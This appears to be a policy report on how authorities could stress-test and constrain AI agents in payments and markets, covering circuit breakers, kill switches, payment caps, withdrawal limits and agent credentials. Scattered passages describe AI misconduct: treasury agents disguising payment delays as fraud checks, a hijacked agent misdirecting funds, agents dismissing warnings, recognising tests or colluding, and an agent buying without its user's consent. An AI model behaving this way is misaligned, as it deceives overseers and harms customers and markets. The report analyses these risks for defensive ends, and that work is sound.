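Every payment has stopped within 13 minutes, although no bank has run out of money. Bank B would have passed if tested alone, because its agent protected its reserves as intended. A £1 billion limit for Banks B and C would have delayed the standstill only until 10:23.

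The simulator pauses when an alert would have reached somebody with authority, say at 10:15, and people take over. They should see only what they would see in reality. Bank C's staff, for example, know that Bank B has stopped paying, but not that the fault lies with Bank A. They can override their agent, call Bank B or ask the central bank for help. The simulator then continues from their decision until the next one that needs a person.

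Afterwards the tester shows the banks what happened, lets them change their settings and runs the fast phase again, as the Bank did with its second round. If all three respond by making their agents more cautious, the second run will probably go worse than the first.

Banks may submit the rules they want their agents to follow rather than the rules the agents actually follow. The tester can catch some of this by running the simulator on data from a real busy day and comparing the simulated payments with the bank's records. This comparison would not have exposed the treasury agents that disguised their delays as fraud checks unless someone had also examined the reasons the agents gave.

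### Simulated participants or the firms' own AI agents

The simulator could be an agent-based model. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining this as a computer simulation of many decision-makers and institutions that interact through set rules. The "agents" are simulated banks, funds or households and need not use AI. Central banks have used such models for payment systems since the early 2000s and, since the 2008 crisis, mostly for financial stability. In these models, every participant can be different, and small changes in behaviour can add up to a sudden collapse.

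The alternative is to put the AI agents that firms use into a sandbox, a closed copy of the market or payment system where their actions have no real effects.

An agent-based model is expensive to build but very cheap to run repeatedly, whereas in a sandbox each decision costs money. Suppose 200 AI agents each make 60 decisions in a simulated hour, at 5 pence per decision, and the tester repeats the hour 100 times to see how much the results vary. Testing one scenario with one set of safeguards would then cost £60,000. With an agent-based model, testers can try hundreds of combinations of scenarios and safeguards overnight, which matters because rules can have unwanted side effects. In one Austrian central bank model that Borsos and colleagues describe, banning short sales (bets on a falling price) made prices less volatile but extreme falls more likely. The effects of the rules tested also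 depended on which others were in force.

The sandbox shows agents' choices more realistically than a simulation does. A real treasury agent might start disguising its delays without anyone suggesting it, while a simulated bank can only use the tricks its programmer included. Similarly, the Bank of England has said that models struggle to capture people's complex behaviour in a crisis. But the agent may recognise the sandbox as a test. The sandbox also has to be properly closed, unlike AISI's test in July.

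Confidentiality is a problem for both sandboxes and agent-based models. A rival who knew what triggers a bank's AI agent could predict when the bank would sell, and an attacker could use the same information to make it stop paying. After November's breach at South Korea's Financial Security Institute, banks may well hesitate to send such files to an assessor. For a sandbox, each bank could keep its agent on its own computers and exchange only simulated payments and orders with the authority. The agent's instructions would stay private, though the authority would still need to know which model the agent uses. For an agent-based model, the authority could use averages for groups of similar banks, but these might hide the one unusual setting that starts a disruption.

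It makes sense to use the sandbox only to learn how AI agents behave in a few dozen situations, then put those results into a model that can be run thousands of times. BIS's Project Logos may provide some of this for investment funds.

A model that is continually updated with data from the system it copies is often called a digital twin. A twin of a payment system would start each run from that morning's reserves and queues, so it would avoid the problem of hedge fund positions changing after the reference date. It would need almost live data from every major participant, and even if it reproduced those positions perfectly, it could still get the behaviour wrong. The Bank is taking a more modest approach to markets by building up its own models, and it intends to update the findings of the first exercise from time to time.

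### The data an authority needs

Central banks already have good records of large payments, because these settle on their own books, but they know much less about who or what decided to send each payment.

| Data | Use in the test | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version behind each AI agent, including inside suppliers' software | Finding banks that one fault would affect together | A bank may not know which model its supplier uses |
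| Actions allowed without approval, with limits per payment and per hour | Capping the damage in the fast phase | Published survey results for Britain give levels of autonomy but no sums |
| Instructions, triggers and the date of the last change | Playing the fast phase | Settings are confidential and change often |
| Fallback for each service, and who provides it | Adding up demands on the same backup | Banks cannot see one another's plans |
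| Payments and orders labelled as an AI agent's work | Checking simulated behaviour against real behaviour | Banks cannot reliably recognise customers' agents |
| Time taken to stop each agent in the latest drill | Deciding when people take over | Some banks may never have held a drill |

Detailed data is worth the extra effort. Borsos and colleagues cite American research on flash crashes, which are sudden price collapses that soon reverse. That research found that the best early warnings came from detailed trading records that usually only regulators and exchanges can see.

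Even good data will have gaps. Participants in the Bank's exercise were larger than the typical firm, so staff scaled up the answers and made a judgement about the pension schemes that had not taken part. Extrapolating like this would be riskier for AI agents, because a small bank may buy a ready-made agent from a supplier while a large one builds its own. An authority could then learn little about small banks from large banks' answers. An authority short of time should probably begin by asking about the model, the permissions and the fallback, since a bank can report these without revealing its trading strategy.

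### Signs of a faulty exercise

An exercise can run smoothly, produce a long document and still miss the danger. If every participant reports that it would cope, the tester should look at what they are all relying on. For each backup, this means calculating

load = total planned use ÷ capacity available at that moment.

A load above 1 means some of the plans will fail. In the Bank's first exercise, the load on banks' willingness to hold corporate bonds was about 1.6 (£6.5 billion ÷ £4 billion). For AI agents, the shared backup could be a second model supplier, the telephone line to the payment system or a small group of contractors who can repair the software. There may also be no backup. Mackinnon and Benjamin warned that complex wholesale payment services, tailored to particular customers, may have no substitute and may be impossible to move to another provider.

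Stop controls are another weak point, because "we would switch it off" is an easy answer to write. A tester should be suspicious if every bank gives the same stopping time. Some banks may also forget that switching off an AI agent doesn't recall the payments it has already sent. Testers can address these problems by asking for the date and result of each bank's last drill and, in one run, making the switch fail without warning the players. The exercise should be able to continue after that failure, since otherwise it tests only the switch.

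When a scenario ends too early, the final figures have queues still growing, emergency loans still outstanding, or reserves still falling. If the three-bank simulation had stopped at 10:10, it would have ended with Bank C paying normally and holding £1.8 billion, three minutes before Bank C's agent stopped. The tester can make the run half as long again and see whether the conclusion changes. A short scenario is fine if the tester is clear about what it leaves out. The Bank's ten-day scenario was long enough to study a scramble for cash, but too short for banks to learn how many of their ordinary loans would go bad.

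It is also a bad sign if nobody changes an answer between rounds. This probably means that the feedback was too vague or that staff were defending what they had already submitted, although the participants may have predicted one another perfectly.

### What authorities do with the results

The first use of the results is to correct firms' expectations. A fund manager who learns that banks would refuse to lend more through repo can hold more cash or arrange a committed loan in advance. The Bank of England published a summary of the mismatched expectations so that firms outside the exercise could check their own plans. The Bank says its 2024 cyber test came with a method firms can use to work out how an operational incident might grow into a financial crisis.

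Authorities also change their own tools and rules. The Bank was already preparing a facility to lend directly to eligible insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds if the gilt market broke down, and the refusals to provide repo strengthened the case for it. The Pensions Regulator planned to improve its data on what schemes would sell. After the 2022 cyber test, the Financial Policy Committee revised its impact tolerance for payments. Organisers of the 2018 rehearsal checked and found that the sector had carried out the recommendations from the previous one.

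If an authority published the finding that nine banks would stop making payments when one model failed, it would help the banks' customers but also anyone who wanted to attack that model. The Bank removed the scales from one of its charts to keep firms anonymous. An authority testing AI agents could tell each bank privately about its own weak settings and publish only the overall pattern across banks.

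Britain's next opportunity is the Bank's 2027 operational stress test, which comes a year earlier than the two-year gap between past tests suggested. The Bank confirmed in November that the test would include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter. The test will examine how firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. If the Bank also collected the agents' settings, it could rerun the simulated phase whenever a major supplier released a new model, and call people back only when the result changed.

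## Halting trading

A standstill was the harm in the three-bank simulation, but stock exchanges sometimes halt trading on purpose. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices have moved by a set amount, giving traders time to check the news, find cash and decide whether to buy. American exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, which Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* attributes to panic selling set off by an automated trading strategy.

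### Who can stop trading

An exchange can pause trading in the whole market or in a single share, and a trading firm can shut down its own software. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, approves the exchanges' rules for pauses.

| Control | Trigger | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt at 7% and again at 13%; closed for the day at 20% | Nobody on the day; exchanges' software applies the rule |
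| US single-share pause | The price is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% from its recent average for large companies and 10% for most others | Pause of at least five minutes | The exchange that lists the share, under a common rule |
| EU and UK single-security pause | A large move away from a reference price | Usually an auction lasting a few minutes | Each trading venue, which sets its own thresholds under its regulator's supervision |
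| Order limits | An order or a total position is too large, or a price too far from the market | Software rejects the order | The firm, or the broker it trades through |
| Kill switch | Staff or software detect a fault | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | The firm; an exchange or broker can also cut it off |

A fall of 7% or 13% does not halt the American stock market if it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. After an exchange pauses trading in a single share, it holds an auction, in which it collects buy and sell orders and picks the price at which the most shares can trade. EU and British rules do not include a market-wide circuit breaker tied to a share index. European trading venues decide separately when to pause a share, so it may be paused on one and still trade on another.

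American brokers must check orders against their limits before sending them to an exchange. EU rules, which Britain kept after leaving, require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, and to run monitoring that alerts them within five seconds of a problem.

These controls mostly protect exchanges. Dealers and their clients trade most gilts and corporate bonds directly with one another, so nobody can pause all trading in them.

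### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in the Flash Crash. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the futures regulator described how a fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders then passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

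The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because further orders threatened to push the price down too far. When trading resumed, there were more buyers, and the price soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but one case can't prove it, since buyers may have been about to return anyway. Five seconds is too short even for a phone call, so most of the new buy orders must have come from other trading programs.

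Many shares kept falling for several more minutes. In over 300 securities, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. level, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by a little over 9%. Under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. The SEC approved trading pauses for single shares within weeks, and the present market-wide thresholds took effect in 2013.

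### Knight Capital and the limits inside a firm

Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new software on seven of its eight servers before trading on 1 August 2012. The eighth still held old code, which the day's orders reactivated. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight's system was handling 212 customer orders when it began sending millions of its own. It made over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

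Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made it worse because the old code began running there too. A stress test that assumes staff will identify the fault correctly at the first attempt would miss mistakes like this one and the wrong first diagnosis in the ECB's 2025 payment outage.

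Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, a $500 million cap on the firm's total positions would have stopped the system in less than four minutes. Market pauses were a poor substitute for a cap. The SEC found 37 stocks in which Knight made most of the trades and the price moved by more than 10%, the usual threshold for a pause at the time. In most of the other 117, Knight was losing money without moving prices enough to trigger a pause.

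A limit also has to be hard to override. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let $189 billion through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. A person can at least recognise such a mistake afterwards, but an AI agent that can dismiss warnings might treat them as obstacles to its task. Its limits should therefore sit in separate software that the agent has no permission to change.

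### When pauses come too often

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a steep fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and is itself traded like a share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had not opened or were paused, so dealers could not be sure what the baskets were worth and could not easily hedge. They bought less, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

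A fall in a fund's price could pause its trading, and if few buyers joined the auction, the fund might reopen and then hit the next limit. The S&P 500 fell too little that morning to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Exchanges can now extend a pause and widen the range of possible auction prices until buy and sell orders match. Testing pauses one share at a time can miss wider effects, because a pause that looks sensible for one company may deprive traders elsewhere of a price they need.

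### Do traders rush towards the threshold?

If traders know that trading will halt if the price falls to a certain level, they may hurry to sell before it gets there. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that trading early in this way could make price swings larger. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price.

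*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known modern version. In its model, investors disagree about the outlook, so the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The optimists can tolerate this debt while the market is open because they can sell when prices fall. During a halt they cannot sell, and a further fall could wipe out everything they own. So as prices approach the threshold that triggers a halt, the optimists sell to repay their loans, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. Prices then fall further and swing more, and trading increases.

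Larger swings matter a great deal near a threshold. Suppose the market is down 5% and a breaker will halt it at 7%. If prices move at random with no trend,

chance of reaching the threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(distance ÷ (σ × √hours))),

where σ is the standard deviation of an hour's price change and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ at 1 percentage point, the chance of falling another 2 points in the next hour is about 5%. If nervous selling doubles σ to 2 points, the chance is about 32%. This is how a breaker can make its own use more likely, as Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had concluded in an earlier draft.

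China provides the most dramatic evidence. Its breaker, introduced at the start of 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. On 4 January the index was down 5% just after lunch and 7% within about seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it hit the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the trading day was over by 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, and the securities regulator acknowledged some magnet effect. MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, quotes him as saying the breaker "was clearly not a successful experiment". Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts fell short.

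But investors had other reasons to sell that week, as the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares in Shanghai lost more than a fifth of their value over the month, much of it after the breaker was removed. The worst feature of the design was probably the gap of only 2 points between the thresholds, because anyone who had not sold by the first halt had good reason to fear being locked in until the next day.

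The American thresholds are 6 points apart. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on four days:

| Date | Time of halt | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | As the market opened | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The market never fell by 13%, so there was no repeat of China's second rush. A working group led by the exchanges reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and that it had found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to develop. Chen and colleagues found that market data supported their model. Chen also questioned whether the market needed to pause so often during a shock to the real economy, when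 prices had good reason to fall.

Studies of price limits also disagree. A price limit forbids trades in a share beyond a certain price and can last all day, so it may frighten sellers more than a short halt. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites research that found a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach the limit, in 439 Taiwanese stocks and in Korea. It also cites an earlier study of American bond futures, in which prices tended to turn back from the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that Chinese limits calmed trading, but mentions a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than others did. The Tehran result is mildly worrying because AI agents will probably follow thresholds at least as closely as professional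 traders do.

The disagreement arises partly because a fair comparison is hard to make. Prices usually swing more when they are falling, with or without a circuit breaker, so high volatility just above a threshold does not by itself show that traders are rushing to sell before a halt. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, still call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". The evidence suggests that such a rush is a real danger when a long closure is near, and a much smaller one when the next halt is short and the following threshold is far away.

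### What changes when AI agents trade

A pause in trading helps if it brings in people or information that would otherwise have arrived too late. Suppose a false report of fraud at a company leads to £50 million of sell orders, £40 million from AI agents and £10 million from people. Buyers want only £20 million of shares, so the exchange pauses trading. Over the next five minutes, people cancel half of their sell orders and buyers add another £10 million of orders. If the agents keep their orders, sell orders still exceed buy orders, £45 million to £30 million, and the price falls again when trading resumes. If the company denies the report and the agents cancel 80% of their orders, only £13 million of sell orders remain and the price should recover.

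In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in prices because other programs were willing to buy. Wang and Saxena's experiment with a fake headline suggests that agents built on similar models might not disagree enough for some to buy while others sell. A longer pause may not help if the fault is in the model itself. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update in 2024. If a model's supplier took as long, a 15-minute halt would end about an hour too early.

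Halts may also push agents to trade in other markets. In Subrahmanyam's theory, the prospect of a halt drives traders from the main market to a smaller one, where prices then swing more. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges did not. During a pause, an agent with the necessary permissions could check every open venue in seconds and find options a person might not think of, such as selling a similar fund in another country. Round-the-clock trading will add venues and hours. It also requires new limits, and participants at an SEC roundtable warned that a proposed price band could leave shares trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

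Finally, agents may learn the threshold. Human traders know the American thresholds because exchanges publish them. But an agent trained by trial and error, like the Q-learning agents in the fund experiment, could learn to sell when prices have fallen 6% without anyone telling it about the breaker or noticing the pattern. If many agents learned to do this, others would have to sell at 5% to get out first. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). An attacker who controlled some agents could also push prices to a known threshold to shut the market.

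An exchange could respond by keeping its thresholds secret or varying them at random, though investors would then find it harder to plan for a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, and shows in a model that this weakens the magnet effect. Agents might eventually learn that trigger too, but they would no longer have a reason to rush to trade before the price reaches a fixed level.

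### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

Breeden asked in June whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. By the end of September, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

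The Bank's AI Consortium, which brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities, has been more doubtful. At its February meeting, members said that agents may make decisions so quickly that kill switches and circuit breakers come too late, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some worried that shutting off a system with a kill switch could also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI differs from the algorithms that have traded for decades. Members replied that AI can respond differently to the same situation, and on a larger scale.

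The doubt about speed applies mainly to halts that need a person's judgement. The futures exchange's pause in 2010 was automatic, and so are limits on orders. *On AI and Financial Stability* argues that authorities will eventually need their own AI agents because people will be too slow to intervene. But such an agent could make the same mistakes as the agents it polices, while a fixed rule can act just as quickly and requires no judgement.

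A price-based breaker works whether or not AI caused the fall, so a special stop for AI would add most when prices have not yet moved, for example when a supplier discovers overnight that its model misreads a certain kind of company announcement. It could also help with errors that build up slowly. According to the minutes of the consortium's June meeting, a workshop on contagion distinguished trouble that spreads within minutes from correlated errors that may become visible only when someone compares several firms. Another workshop, on novel uses of AI, proposed that firms identify the type of failure, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls defined in advance.

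To stop only the faulty agents, an authority would have to know which orders are theirs. EU and British rules already require firms to record which algorithm chose and executed each order, but these records do not show which AI model the algorithm relies on. The Financial Policy Committee raised a similar problem with transactions in general in its November assessment, Business Quarter reported. Firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was authorised to do.

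The authority would also have to consider how much other traders depended on the agents' orders. In the example of the false report, suppose AI agents had placed £15 million of the £20 million in buy orders before the pause. Stopping all AI agents would remove £40 million of sell orders, but leave only £5 million of buy orders to meet £10 million of sell orders from people. The value of sell orders would still be twice that of buy orders, in a much smaller market where a single order could move the price sharply. Letting agents reduce their existing positions but not add to them might do less damage, though it would be harder to enforce.

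Autonomous trading is still rare enough that authorities have time to work this out. Human traders call it "a long way off", partly because of the danger of rogue agents (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Dempster (2026), who works in the brokerage industry, wants brokers to improve their controls before the market forces them to (*AI's Next Flash Crash?*). Starting with firms' own controls seems right, because a firm can cap its agents' positions now, whereas a market-wide AI stop would need labels, legal powers and an agreed definition of "faulty", which does not yet exist.

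### What a stress test should record

A tester can run the same shock several times, changing only the rule for halting trading. One version has no circuit breaker, one has the published thresholds, one has thresholds the agents cannot know in advance, and one halts only the AI agents. Agents that learn by trial and error should train under each version first. Otherwise they will have no reason to anticipate the halt, and the test will not show a rush to trade before it.

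| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high figure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the threshold | Share of runs that reach a 7% fall with the breaker − share that reach it without | Agents sell early to avoid being locked in |
| Pressure on reopening | Sell orders ÷ buy orders at the last price before the pause | The pause brought in too few buyers or too little information |
| Repeat halts | Further halts in the hour after reopening | The pause was too short, or the auction worked badly |
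| Trading elsewhere | Volume in related markets during the halt ÷ normal volume at that time | Agents moved to venues that were still open |
| Damage before the stop | Value of faulty trades from the first one until the last | Limits were too loose or detection too slow |
| Buyers lost | Share of buy orders near the current price that come from the stopped agents | The stop could make prices jump |
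| Cash shortfall | Payments due during the halt − cash available without selling | The halt has turned a market problem into a payment problem |

The first measure needs many runs. Suppose the market falls 7% in 12% of runs without a breaker and in 18% with one. With 1,000 separate runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

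The tester should estimate the damage before the stop using the stopping times from the firm's own drills, and should include the positions that remain after the software is off. Knight Capital still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares when its system stopped, and selling them in a falling market would have added to its loss. The drill should also check whether the switch cancels orders already waiting at an exchange, because those orders may still execute after the agent can no longer send new ones.

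It is easy to overlook the cash shortfalls that arise when a halt stops firms from selling shares to fund payments that are still due. Suppose a fund has to deliver £300 million of collateral by 4 p.m. It holds £180 million in cash and plans to sell shares for the rest. If a 20% fall closes the market at 2 p.m., the fund is £120 million short and will probably ask its bank for a loan at the same time as the bank's other clients. The tester should add these requests to the demand for loans in the payment model, since the banks may need the same reserves to make their own payments.

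## Limiting payments, withdrawals and agents' access, and restoring service

Most payments fall due at a fixed time, whereas nobody has to buy or sell shares while an exchange is closed. A company has to pay wages on the last Friday of the month, a fund has to deliver collateral by 4 p.m., and a buyer of bonds has to pay on the settlement date. If a bank stops sending payments and the deadlines stay the same, its customers default on debts they had the money to pay. Some of these defaults are hard to reverse. If a central counterparty doesn't receive a fund's margin, it may close out the fund's positions that evening, and restarting the bank's systems the next morning won't restore them.

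An authority that halts payments can also postpone the deadlines for making them. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week, and people got by on credit and improvised local currencies. If a country did this today, its banks' debts abroad would still fall due. Banks and authorities therefore need safeguards that slow or block some payments and let the rest through.

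### Caps and delays

A cap limits how much an agent can send before somebody stops it. The hijacked treasury agent in the earlier scenario misdirected £750 million in five hours, and an hourly cap of £40 million would have reduced that to £200 million. A cap on each payment would have helped much less, because the agent could have split the money into smaller sums. A bank can also set a far lower cap for accounts it has never paid. This would restrict payments to most of the thief's accounts without affecting regular suppliers.

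Capping agents' payments creates a backlog. Suppose a bank's agents normally send £500 million an hour, and the bank limits them to £300 million an hour from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. while staff investigate a warning. By 3 p.m., £1 billion is waiting. If the agents can then send £700 million an hour, but £500 million of that is new business, they clear only £200 million of the backlog each hour. When the payment system closes at 6 p.m., £400 million is still unsent. The bank could exempt critical payments from the cap, but somebody other than the agent has to decide which payments are critical.

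Delaying a payment gives staff time to check it. In February 2016, thieves targeting Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept its dollars. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, and held the other 30, worth about $850 million. Some of the orders apparently drew attention by chance, because a bank's address contained a word that was also on a sanctions list. Since October 2024, British law has let payment firms hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

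Most of the payments a bank holds for checking will be genuine. Suppose a bank sends 50,000 payments a day, 20 of which are wrong, and its checks flag 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the rest. Staff then have to examine 18 wrong payments and about 500 genuine ones. At 15 minutes each, that is a full day's work for 16 people. Delaying the genuine payments may harm customers, for example by causing a house purchase to fall through.

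Holding payments is also a poor remedy when an agent is already delaying them. The treasury agents in the second scenario hid their late payments among those held for fraud checks, so a bank that gives its staff more freedom to hold payments should not give its agents the same freedom.

### Refusing to pay, and disconnection

In the New York outage model, a bank that cannot send payments accumulates the money it receives. The other banks can prevent this by holding back what they owe it. Suppose Bank A normally sends £200 million an hour to each of five banks and receives the same amount from each, but cannot send payments between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Each of the five banks will be £1 billion short by 3 p.m. if they all keep paying Bank A, but only £100 million short if they stop after half an hour.

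Bank A's customers don't receive money they are owed. A firm that has sold a warehouse, for example, doesn't get its money, although the buyer has paid and the buyer's bank is working normally. Restarting payments is also harder. At 3 p.m. Bank A has £5 billion of payments to send and £2.5 billion of reserves, while the other five banks have £4.5 billion to send to it. If each side waits for the other to go first, neither pays. Some payment systems, including CHAPS, can match payments that offset one another and settle them at the same time. Bank A would then need only £0.5 billion of its own reserves to clear the queue.

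A notice from the payment system's operator that a bank cannot send payments is a safer trigger for cutting payments to that bank than an AI agent's own judgement, though the notice will come later. In March 2023 the largest American banks used their own judgement when they cut payments to weaker ones. An agent might make the same decision on less evidence, for instance because a payment is 20 minutes late. If the other bank's agent then does the same, two healthy banks could stop paying each other.

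Disconnecting a bank from the network immediately stops a hijacked agent's payments, but it also stops all legitimate ones. After the 2023 ransomware attack on ICBC, staff at its American brokerage reportedly had a messenger carry settlement details to other firms on a USB stick.

| What the bank's agent is doing | If other banks refuse to pay it | If the operator disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending nothing | Reserves stay in circulation, but the bank's customers wait | Helps only if an infection could spread |
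| Sending wrong payments | The bank runs out of reserves sooner | Wrong payments stop, and so do correct ones |
| Holding back payments to save reserves | Other agents may retaliate | The shortage at other banks gets worse |

A tester should therefore give participants unclear information about the fault and see which of these measures they choose. A bank that has practised only for an outage may refuse to pay a bank that is rapidly losing money.

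### Limits on withdrawals

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, gave the classic argument for suspending withdrawals. To see how it works, suppose 100 depositors each put £1 in a bank, which invests the money for two years. The investment doubles if the bank leaves it alone, but returns only the original £1 if the bank ends it after one year. Twenty depositors will turn out to need their money after a year, and the bank promises £1.25 to anyone who withdraws then. If w depositors withdraw early, each of the others gets

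payout for waiting = 2 × (100 − 1.25w) ÷ (100 − w).

If only the 20 withdraw, those who wait get about £1.88. But if more than 60 withdraw, waiting pays less than £1.25, so a depositor who expects this does better to withdraw too. In a full run, the bank has nothing left after the eightieth withdrawal, and the last 20 depositors lose everything.

The bank can prevent a run just by announcing that it will stop paying after the twentieth withdrawal. Depositors who don't need their money early are then sure of £1.88 if they wait, so they have no reason to rush.

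The argument depends on the bank knowing how many people need their money. If 30 do, ten of them cannot pay their bills. Diamond and Dybvig concluded that deposit insurance works better than suspending withdrawals when the number is uncertain. In their model, patient depositors don't mind being shut out for a year as long as their money is safe. In a cyber run, however, a company with wages to pay is afraid of losing access for even a day, so a bank that suspended withdrawals would cause the loss of access its depositors feared.

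American money market funds provide the best modern evidence. In 2014 the SEC let prime funds charge investors a fee to withdraw, or suspend withdrawals (a "gate") for up to ten business days, if assets that the fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total assets. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi, 2014) showed in a model that investors who suspect a gate is coming may rush to withdraw before it takes effect.

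In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds within two weeks. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that redemptions sped up at funds whose liquid assets were closer to 30% of their total, the level below which a fund could restrict withdrawals. No fund imposed restrictions, so the prospect was apparently enough to speed up redemptions. Some investors would have left the funds with the least cash anyway, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. Funds had to publish their liquid assets every day, so an AI agent could check every fund each morning and withdraw at 32%, before restrictions were allowed.

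The SEC removed the gates in 2023. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, and required institutional prime funds to charge a fee when a day's net redemptions exceed 5% of assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee makes redeeming investors pay for the asset sales they cause. It still takes effect at a threshold, but investors who redeem then lose a small part of their money rather than access to all of it.

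Limits can also apply to where money goes. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015 and restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day, but people could still pay by card and make transfers within the country. This kept trade going while restricting the main ways to take money out of Greek banks, which were cash withdrawals and transfers abroad. Such limits would not stop agents from moving deposits between domestic banks.

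Banking Dive reports that Bill Foster told American regulators in June that they were unprepared for agents to cause a run, and urged them to "come up with a plan". One option is a permanent limit on transfers that agents make without a person's approval. Suppose agents control £18.4 billion of the invented bank's £92 billion of deposits. If each agent could move only 10% of its owner's balance a day, agents could withdraw at most £1.84 billion on the first day. Because the limit would always be in force, nobody would have a reason to rush to withdraw before a threshold triggers it. But an agent would need ten days to move everything, so it may start withdrawing on weaker evidence of trouble. The bank would also have to recognise which transfers come from agents.

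### Credentials, consent and revocation

If an agent logs in with a treasurer's password, the bank has to lock out the treasurer to stop the agent, and the agent's payments appear in the bank's records as the treasurer's. If each agent has its own credentials, the bank can cut off a single agent within seconds and list every payment it made.

Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) reports that the safeguards Barr discussed in his November speech were authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on agents, and constraints based on rules and values. Under specific consent, a customer who lets an agent read a balance has not also let it send money. Barr did not present any of these safeguards as new regulation.

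Technical limits are the most dependable of the four, because an agent may ignore the others. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* describes a mild case in which an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user, a *Washington Post* journalist, to confirm. The agent's own guardrails should have prevented this but didn't. A $20 limit enforced by the card company would have blocked the purchase whatever the agent decided.

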